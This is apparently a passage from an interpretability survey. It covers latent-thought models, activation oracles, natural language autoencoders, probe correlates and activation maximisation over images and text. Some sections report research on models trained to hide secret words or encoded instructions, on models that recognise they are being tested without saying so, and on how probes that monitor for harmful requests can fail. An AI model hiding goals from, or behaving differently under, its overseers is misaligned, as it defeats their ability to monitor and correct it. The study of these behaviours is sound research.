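The logit lens avoids one of the main worries about probes because it can't learn a task from labels. But its readings may still have little to do with how the model gets its answer, as *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* shows for latent reasoning models. These models feed their own activations back in as the next input for several steps before they answer, whereas most language models that reason step by step write the steps as text. Researchers call the activations that are fed back latent thoughts.

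Earlier studies had found what looked like reasoning in models' latent thoughts. On puzzles that require following links through a graph, the thoughts of a model called Coconut seemed to contain several possible routes at first and then only the correct one, as in a breadth-first search. On school arithmetic problems, researchers using the logit lens found correct intermediate results in the thoughts of a model called CODI, as if the model were using them as a scratchpad.

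The study retrained both models from GPT-2 small and added controls. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but used fixed, learned "pause" tokens in place of the thoughts, so it fed no activations back. It showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut on the graph puzzles. On arithmetic, the logit lens found correct intermediate results at its pause tokens more often than in CODI's thoughts. So neither pattern is evidence of the special mechanism proposed in the earlier studies.

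The researchers then removed the thoughts (or pause tokens) at test time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with a disrupted training schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

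Coconut solved the graph puzzles just as well without the thoughts that seemed to show it searching. In arithmetic, Coconut and CODI clearly relied on their thoughts, but how legible the thoughts were did not reliably show how much they mattered. More correct intermediate results could be read from the pause tokens than from CODI's thoughts, yet removing the pause tokens lowered the score by 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI's thoughts. The version of Coconut with the disrupted schedule even did better at arithmetic without its thoughts.

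Removal can understate a thought's role, because the model may have another way to reach the answer. So the researchers also amplified the part of each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. On the graph puzzles, strong amplification changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did, and they conclude that influence is a matter of degree. But they amplified by factors of up to 100, and the effects at such strengths may be quite different from what the thoughts do on an ordinary puzzle. The main experiments also used only a small model and six latent steps.

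### Activation Oracles

A probe answers one fixed question and the logit lens answers in single tokens. Researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations from the original, which they call the target model. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

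h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This intervenes on the oracle but leaves the target alone, so as a way of studying the target it is still passive.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target has hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about them. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle is given the activations from up to 20 tokens of text and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

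The tests used targets with something to hide, and the oracles had never seen activations from these modified models.

- **Secret words:** twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.
- **Secret instructions:** a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier internal method. A summary of the work by Anthropic adds that here simply prompting the target to reveal the secret worked better.
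- **Bad advice:** the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on, say, risky financial advice. It did about as well as a specialised method, with an average of 2 out of 5, which corresponds to naming the subject of the fine-tuning.
- **Invented people:** the target had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt contained only a name. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% in the open models, and reached 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5.

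These are real gains on hard tasks, but the oracle was still wrong most of the time about the secret words and the invented people. It also gives an answer even without good grounds, so a user can't easily tell the correct 21% from the rest.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without them. Their system, an NLA for short, consists of two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Training minimises the average squared error

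L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², which is 0 for always guessing the average activation h̄ and 1 for perfect recovery.

If training starts from plain copies of the target, the verbaliser writes nonsense. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise text snippets and fine-tuned both copies on pairs of summaries and activations, which brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4. In the main phase, the verbaliser writes descriptions and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns to recover activations from the current descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from ordinary language. The final systems explain 0.6–0.8 of the variance. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main phase took a day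 and a half on 16 GPUs.

On tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On classification, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that wasn't in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they were about the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

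Unlike most probing studies, the researchers tested some descriptions by intervention. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, although the steering worked only about half the time. The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

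A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, though neither word names a number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't seem to replicate through the public interface.

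### Do the descriptions say more than the input text?

A fluent description can come from the target's computation, the input text that the activations preserve, or the describing model's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these sources in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They used two earlier methods of the same kind on models with about 8 billion parameters. LIT fine-tunes the describing model on questions about activations, much as Activation Oracles are trained, while Patchscopes uses a model without this fine-tuning.

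One study compared LIT and Patchscopes with a model that saw only the input text and the question, using a standard benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses. For Llama 3.1, LIT averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only model 64%. For Ministral, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method reveals anything about the target model's internals. In a follow-up, the study trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This matched LIT on most tasks.

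They then trained the target model on facts about invented people with invented attributes, which the describing model had not been trained on. Both methods scored zero on every attribute. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model was trained on such facts, so a faithful description of the target should again have scored zero. Instead, LIT scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes makes an attempt for every layer. But the target had not been trained on those values, so even a lucky guess must have drawn on what the describing model had learned.

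Karvonen and colleagues' scores of 14% and 35% on their own version of the invented-people test suggest that broader training helps an oracle reach some of the target's knowledge. It isn't clear how much the oracles' other scores depend on the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. Anthropic describes a subtler problem: a target's activations may encode several clues that a user is Irish without the target having drawn that conclusion, and an oracle that reads the same activations may draw it itself.

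A model tends to describe a target model's activations better if it resembles the target. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to say which inputs activate a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each description by how well it predicted the real activations. For ordinary full activations, the correlation was 0.50 when Llama 3.1 8B explained itself and 0.21 when Qwen3 8B explained it. A Llama model nearly nine times larger reached 0.13, which rose to 0.34 after the researchers fitted a map between the two models' activations. Some of the advantage of self-explanation therefore probably comes from sharing an activation format.

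The training of NLAs rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't test whether the descriptions are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. In an extreme case, the verbaliser could write "number 4,071" and the reconstructor could look that number up in a code book. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description explained nothing about the activation.

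Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a false statement in plain English also keeps its meaning when translated. In their data, deleting false claims that were related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still gives the reconstructor evidence that the text is about Korean history.

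A similar system by Chalnev shows that a description can identify an activation without fully describing what it contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

One remedy is to change what the training rewards. With squared error, the reconstructor's best guess is the average of all the activations that fit a description, so two descriptions with the same average can earn the same reward even if one fits a much wider range of activations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead reward descriptions according to the whole distribution of activations that fit them. In three families of open models,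 this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

### When a correlate is enough

Many people use these tools to predict what a model will do or to flag dangerous cases, and don't need to know how the model works. A reliable correlate can be enough for that, just as a falling barometer is useful to a sailor although it doesn't cause the storm. For these uses, a probe that reads sentiment from leftover word information is good enough if it reads sentiment correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* criticises reporting such a probe as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

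Correlates can also suggest hypotheses for researchers to test with other methods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. This finding holds no matter how many of the descriptions' other claims were false.

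Their work on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder case. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Nobody can observe directly what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within the noise. They recommend using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model thinks it is being tested.

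For routine monitoring, a probe is usually more practical than an NLA. A probe computes one dot product per activation, whereas an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each, so applying an NLA to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

A probe that detects only a correlate of its target can become unreliable when the data changes. Suppose a probe meant to detect harmful requests has learned to detect chemistry instead. In its training data, half the requests are harmful, and chemistry comes up in 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. On this data, the probe catches 90% of harmful requests, and 90% of the requests it flags are harmful. Both figures could change on different data.

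- **Harmful requests become rare.** If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The probe catches 90 of them and also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. As long as harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before, the developer can correct the probabilities by adding ln(1/999), about −6.9, to the offset b. The flags are still useful for choosing which requests to examine more closely.
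- **Harmless requests change.** On a homework site for chemistry students, the probe flags everyone. No change to b will help, because chemistry no longer separates the two groups.
- **Harmful requests change.** If people start asking for help with computer viruses instead, the probe misses them all.

Knowing that the model uses the information gives some protection against the last two. If the model's refusals depend on the direction that the probe reads, a new kind of request that changes the probe's reading will also tend to change whether the model refuses. If the direction is only a by-product, the reading can stop matching the behaviour without anyone noticing. The protection is incomplete even when the model does use the direction, because the model may have another way to produce the same behaviour.

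A correlate is also a poor guide to changing the model. In the network with two hidden neurons, the probe for b is perfect, but changing h₂ has no effect on the output.

To find out whether a probe depends on a fragile correlation, the developer needs examples that break it, like the recoloured digits that showed the image classifiers relied on colour. If the probe flags a harmless cookery question only after it is rewritten as a harmless chemistry question, the probe is responding to the topic.

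## How is an input built to excite a chosen unit?

Activation maximisation builds an input that excites a chosen unit, usually by starting from random noise and changing it in small steps that make the unit respond more strongly. A developer who suspects that a probe responds to chemistry can test it with a chemistry question, but nobody knows what to write for an unlabelled unit inside a network, and a dataset search returns only inputs that already exist. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits the idea to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009).

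### The optimisation problem

Write h(x) for the unit's activation on input x. The method looks for

x* = argmax [h(x) − λR(x)],

where argmax means the x that makes the expression largest. R(x) is a penalty that is large for inputs the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed rule, for instance that the length ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) must stay the same.

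A simple linear unit shows why the input's size must be limited. Let h(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, so the weights are w = (3, 4). Doubling x doubles the activation, so without a limit there is no maximum. If x must have length 1, then h(x) = ‖w‖ cos θ = 5 cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and w. The activation is largest when x points in the same direction as w, which gives x* = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5. A penalty can give the same input. With R(x) = ‖x‖² and λ = 2.5, h(x) − λR(x) is largest where its gradient, w − 5x, is zero, which is again at (0.6, 0.8).

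Now suppose that the two inputs are always equal in the data, as in the toy models with inputs a and b. The best input of length 1 with equal components is about (0.707, 0.707), which gives an activation of 7/√2, or about 4.95. A dataset search would return this input. The true optimum activates the unit only 1% more strongly, but its components are unequal, which never happens in the data. The optimum shows that the second input has a larger weight than the first, which can't be learned from the data because on equal inputs this unit behaves exactly like any other whose weights add up to 7.

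The optimum can also be much further from the data, because maximizing h(x) doesn't require x to resemble the data. If the weights are (4, −3), the best input of length 1 is (0.8, −0.6), with an activation of 5, whereas the best input of that length with equal components reaches only 0.71.

### Gradient ascent from noise

For a unit deep inside a network, no formula gives x*, so the search climbs towards it:

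1. Start from random noise.
2. Run the network and record h(x).
3. Use backpropagation to get the gradient ∇h(x).
4. Replace x with x + η∇h(x), where η is a small step size.
5. Apply the constraint, for instance by rescaling x to the fixed length.
6. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. With w = (3, 4), η = 0.1 and a starting input of (1, 0), the activation begins at 3. The first step gives (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling gives (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next two steps raise the activation to 4.56 and 4.80, and it approaches 5 with further steps.

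In a deep network, a unit's activation may have many separate peaks, and a search that adjusts an image step by step to raise the activation stops at whichever peak it happens to climb. Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting image matters by using nine random starts per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the starts no longer led to the same pattern.

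The patterns looked like corners, gratings or parts of digits, and rarely like whole training images. Each one mainly excited the unit it was built for. Erhan and colleagues treat each pattern as a picture of a feature and leave the viewer to decide which real examples would contain that feature.

### Noise that excites a unit

On larger images, fixing the length of the input vector is too weak a constraint. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting images as collections of "hacks", such as extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns and copies of a motif with no overall structure.

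The noise arises partly because an image contains so many numbers. Close to any image, a network is roughly linear, so moving every number by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about ε times the sum of the sizes of all the slopes. A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels contains 154,587 numbers. If the slopes averaged only 0.001 in size, moving each number by 0.01 would raise the activation by about 1.5, although no single change would be noticeable. The architecture also contributes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), explain that layers which skip or pool positions leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

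An experiment with speech measured how much of this noise is specific to a single network. In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 35 spoken commands, then turned 10,000 random inputs per command into inputs it would assign to that command. The classifier assigned 96.8% of the results to the intended command, but a second classifier trained in the same way did so for only 7.6%. Guessing would give about 3%.

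They then repeated the search with a decoder, a network trained to produce speech features from a short code, and adjusted the code instead of the features. The success rate on the original classifier fell slightly, to 92.1%, but the second classifier now agreed on 67.5%. Human listeners also heard more speech in the results, although their ratings were low. On a scale from 1 (no recognisable speech) to 5, the average rating exceeded 1.5 for 23 of the 35 commands with the decoder and for only one without it.

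So the unconstrained search mostly found quirks of one trained network, and adding the decoder steered the search towards patterns that both networks had learned. The quirks are still facts about the first classifier and are useful for finding its weaknesses, but they are less useful for understanding how it recognises the word "left".

### Blurring and random shifts

Yosinski and colleagues made their images more recognisable by cleaning them up after each step. Their update is

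x ← r(x + η∇h(x)),

where r turns an image into a slightly more regular version of itself. One choice is r(x) = (1 − θ)x, which shrinks every pixel value a little and stops a few extreme ones from dominating. Another is a blur, which averages neighbouring pixels and so removes fine noise. They combined several such operations and chose the settings by a random search.

The constructed images sometimes revealed more than the top dataset examples. For one channel, the nine training images with the highest activations suggested that it responded to dog faces, and none contained flowers. Its constructed images partly showed flowers, and the channel also responded to the flowers on a blanket in another picture. A dataset search that included weaker activations might also have found the response to flowers.

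Before each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues randomly shift the image by up to 16 pixels, resize it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops exciting the unit when the image moves, but a large curve or an eye still excites it. They also represent the image as a sum of waves and adjust the strengths of those waves, scaled to treat fine and coarse waves equally at the start. This changes the direction of the ascent without changing the objective. They could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different peaks.

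For a class such as "tiger", the search can maximise either the class's score s or its probability, which is eˢ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the class scores. The probability also rises if the scores of other classes fall, so the search may remove evidence for lions instead of adding evidence for tigers. In some researchers' experience, maximising the score gives better pictures.

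A single picture can also mislead about the range of things that excite a unit. Olah and colleagues therefore build several pictures at once and add a term to the objective that favours differences between them. One unit's single picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. The dataset examples, which included a spoon with a similar texture and colour, broadly supported this. For another unit, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

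Each constraint affects the picture in a way that has nothing to do with the unit:

| Constraint | What it suppresses | What it adds to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length or shrinking | extreme pixel values | moderate contrast |
| Blur | fine noise | soft outlines, even if the unit responds to sharp edges |
| Random shifts, turns and resizing | patterns that need exact alignment | bold shapes, even if the unit is sensitive to exact position |
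| Reward for variety | near-copies | differences, sometimes including irrelevant details such as eyes |

### Learned image generators

Blurs and shifts encode simple assumptions about images. A network trained on photographs can supply much richer ones, as Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, showed. Their generator G turns a code y, a list of numbers, into an image that looks roughly like a photograph. The search adjusts only the code:

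y* = argmax [h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖], with λ = 0.005.

The gradient runs back from the unit through the studied network to the image, then through the generator to the code. Keeping each entry of the code within a range typical of real photographs improved the pictures considerably.

Images made with a generator trained on photographs were far more realistic than earlier ones, but it became harder to tell what the unit had contributed. The paper gives the example of a unit excited by a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, where the grass may or may not matter. It argues that if an image built to excite the lawn-mower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. However, if lawn mowers usually stand on grass in the training photographs, the generator may add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

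Other results also show how much the pictures depend on the generator:

- **Layout:** they trained the generators to reconstruct photographs from the activations at one layer of a network called CaffeNet. Codes from its convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from a later layer that combines information from the whole image gave coherent objects.
- **Match with the studied network:** the pictures were best when the studied network had the same architecture as CaffeNet and got worse as the two became less alike. Greater depth may also have weakened the gradients.
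- **Faces:** the method drew human and animal faces badly, so a poor picture of a face can reflect a weakness of the generator.

The researchers also found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited its unit and how recognisable it was, and they chose their settings based on picture quality. A realistic picture is therefore not evidence that the unit responds especially strongly to it.

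### Matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the constructed image until its distribution of activations in the network is similar to that of about 50 real reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For a unit that stands for a class, the references are random training photographs from that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches from 50 different training images that excite it most, so the method begins with a dataset search.

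The comparison works by sorting. Suppose a channel has three positions, where the constructed image produces the activations (2, 9, 4). For each reference image, the researchers sort the channel's activations, and they then average the sorted lists, which gives, say, (0, 1, 5). The smallest constructed value gets the smallest target and the largest gets the largest, so the targets are (0, 5, 1). The loss is the mean squared difference:

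[(2 − 0)² + (9 − 5)² + (4 − 1)²] / 3 ≈ 9.7.

Gradient descent on the pixels reduces this loss across several layers. An object can appear anywhere in the image because only the sorted values have to match. But an image that repeats the same motif everywhere would have a large loss, because it would fill the channel with high values.

For units inside the network, the researchers also multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the chosen unit. Without these scores, the picture for a unit that detects animals' ears could include grass, because grass is common in the reference patches.

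VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those of earlier methods. VITAL built pictures for the classes of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and also ran them through CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. MACO and the Fourier method, which comes from *Feature Visualization*, both maximise the chosen unit's activation.

| Pictures | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
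|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

They also ran a study in which 58 people rated how well pictures of classes fitted the class names, rated how well pictures for units inside the network fitted real image patches that excite those units, and described pictures of classes in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The free descriptions are the strongest evidence, because the participants had no hint of the right answer. Descriptions of VITAL's pictures had a median similarity to the correct class name more than 0.2 higher than those for the other methods. The second task favours VITAL, since its pictures imitate such patches.

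In a further study, 42 people used the pictures to judge how a unit would respond to changed images, such as ones with a part covered. For nine units inside the network, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. This test is closer to the purpose of the pictures, and the methods differ much less on it.

It is less clear how much we can learn about the chosen unit from a VITAL picture. In the standard version for classes, the loss includes neither the class unit's activation nor its weights. The class affects the picture only through its label, which determines the reference images. The picture therefore shows how earlier layers represent photographs of, say, mushrooms, including features that the class unit may ignore. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores, the picture for one kind of mushroom showed mostly the cap. They acknowledge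 a trade-off between making pictures easy to understand and making them faithful to the network's reasoning.

The researchers also tested wrong references by adding 20 photographs from other classes. CLIP then recognised only 47.3% of the pictures, down from 66.6%, while ResNet-50, the studied network, still recognised 99.9%. So the choice of references can strongly affect how the pictures look even when the studied network recognises nearly all of them.

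Methods that maximise the activation don't always reach high values under their added constraints. Görgün and colleagues compared constructed pictures with the 50 real images that most excited each of 90 units in ResNet-50. The constructed picture produced the higher activation in about 26% of comparisons for MACO, 31% for the Fourier method and 56% for VITAL.

### Searching over text

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but no token lies a small step from "cat" toward "dog". The search could adjust the tokens' embeddings smoothly, but it would usually end at vectors that correspond to no token. Thompson and colleagues point out that the nearest real tokens may excite the unit only weakly. Trying every prompt is impossible because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens.

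The gradient can still suggest which tokens to try. Suppose token a stands at some position in the prompt, and g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing a with b should change the activation by about

(E_b − E_a) · g,

where E_a and E_b are the two embeddings. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which makes about 600,000 possible swaps for a 12-token prompt. A method from 2023 called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) tries a sample of the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

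Prompts built this way are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore developed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also takes account of fluency. Its objective for a prompt t of n tokens is

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ H(m(t≤ᵢ), tᵢ₊₁).

Here f(t) is the unit's activation and m(t≤ᵢ) is a language model's prediction from the first i tokens. H is the negative logarithm of the probability this prediction assigns to the actual next token. The average of H over the prompt is its cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text. The objective is the same kind as for images, with cross-entropy as the penalty R.

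The best λ varies from unit to unit, so EPO uses several at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Use the gradient to pick the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced by one of these.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies, and for each λ keep the copy with the highest L_λ.
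5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts but one, to help the search escape from dead ends.

A run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor and produced prompts ranging from fluent ones with moderate activations to garbled ones with high activations. For example, one prompt for a neuron in Pythia-12B had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, while a more garbled one had 10.16 and 8.16. When the score is activation minus λ times cross-entropy, the garbled prompt scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99), and the fluent one scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 to 2.00). Their scores are equal when λ is about 0.6.

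### The "example" neuron

Both prompts come from the search on neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to "example" and also to "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random starts. The table shows the relevant part of some of the prompts. For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| Part of the prompt | Cross-entropy of the whole prompt | Activation |
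|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The misspellings and the Spanish word suggest that the neuron responds to more than one exact string. Because it responded strongly to combinations of such phrases, the researchers proposed that it detects several phrases at once. However, each activation comes from a whole prompt, so the other tokens may contribute to it. The researchers checked this for some other neurons by replacing one token at a time and measuring how much the activation fell.

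At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to that of ordinary text, the constructed prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. This result does not establish whether such prompts show how the neuron behaves on ordinary text.

The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who did a single run and reached an activation well below 5 might have missed the pattern, because the neuron also responds to unrelated text at that level.

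For neuron 1,000 in layer 3, the search again found prompts that produced higher activations than the dataset did, but these prompts had no clear theme. Words such as "nodal" and "modules", numbered lists and the word "depending" all seemed to excite the neuron. A stronger input does not help much when a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

### Comparing search methods on sparse-autoencoder latents

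Sparse autoencoder latents are more likely than neurons to respond to a single theme, so later studies used them as targets. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) chose 205 latents from two language models, selecting for variety in how often the latents fire, how many different words excite them and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

EPO often gets stuck when it can replace only one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, for example, changing either one alone may produce nonsense, even though changing both would help. Two variants of EPO can change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for new versions. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that excite the latent most, along with some random others, and has another language model fill in the rest.

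The comparison included only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, to exclude gibberish. Plain EPO excited the latent more strongly than its top dataset example in 95% of cases, and EPO-Inpainting did so in 97%. GPT-4o alone did so in only 17%, although it had the latent's description and top examples. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents.

The 95% may be partly due to the generous limit on cross-entropy. A value of 9 is almost five standard deviations above the average for a short passage from the Pile, although the two studies measured texts of different lengths. In an earlier test with random directions in Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues found that EPO reached higher activations than a scan of 100 million tokens when they allowed any text, but slightly lower ones when they counted only constructed prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

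The constructed texts also corrected some descriptions of latents. One latent's top examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search found that famous people from the past excited it more strongly. Another latent fired mostly on the number "1", but its Neuronpedia description was misleading. GPT-4o relied on that description, so its texts hardly excited the latent, while the gradient-based searches found the number.

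Cardoso and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their method, ADAPT, first grows prompts by adding tokens that are likely under the language model and keeps the prompts that excite the latent most. It then improves them by swapping tokens, choosing some swaps from the gradient and others from the model's predictions. It develops separate groups of prompts in parallel so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6%, and a search that only adds likely tokens on 84.0%.

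The two studies got opposite results for the older methods, GCG and EPO. GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents in Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92% in Graham and colleagues' benchmark. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when they compared activations and gave GCG six independent prompts, while Graham and colleagues excluded most of GCG's output as too garbled.

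The prompts with higher activations were also easier to understand. When three raters judged the prompts for 60 latents, the clarity of GCG's prompts correlated with their activation at about 0.65. Nguyen and colleagues had found no such relationship for images. Many latents respond to a particular word or topic, so a text usually has to contain that word or topic to excite the latent strongly, whereas an image can excite a unit through patterns people don't recognise.

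Cardoso and colleagues also examined why the search is so unreliable. Among the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, those ranked near the top were hardly more likely to bring an improvement than those near the bottom, although they accounted for more of the large improvements. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a token is a large change. The gradient also undervalued many helpful punctuation and formatting tokens.

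The starting prompt matters too. In a test on 50 latents, mostly difficult ones, GCG ran three times from a fluent prompt and three times from random tokens. The fluent start led to the higher activation in 62% of cases. Even among runs from the same prompt, the median gap between the best and worst results was 20% of the latent's highest activation in the dataset. A weak result may therefore only mean that the search started from a poor prompt, whereas anyone can confirm a strong result by running the model on the prompt it found.

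## Do constructed inputs show what the model does with real ones?

A constructed picture that strongly excites a unit shows that the unit can respond to that picture. Researchers usually want to know what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs or text, and a constructed input helps with that only if it lets them predict how the unit will behave on those ordinary inputs. Several groups have measured how well people can make such predictions.

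### Predicting activations from pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied channels in Inception V1, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. For each channel, participants saw reference pictures that excite it strongly and others that excite it least. They then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, excites it more. The references were either photographs or pictures constructed with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

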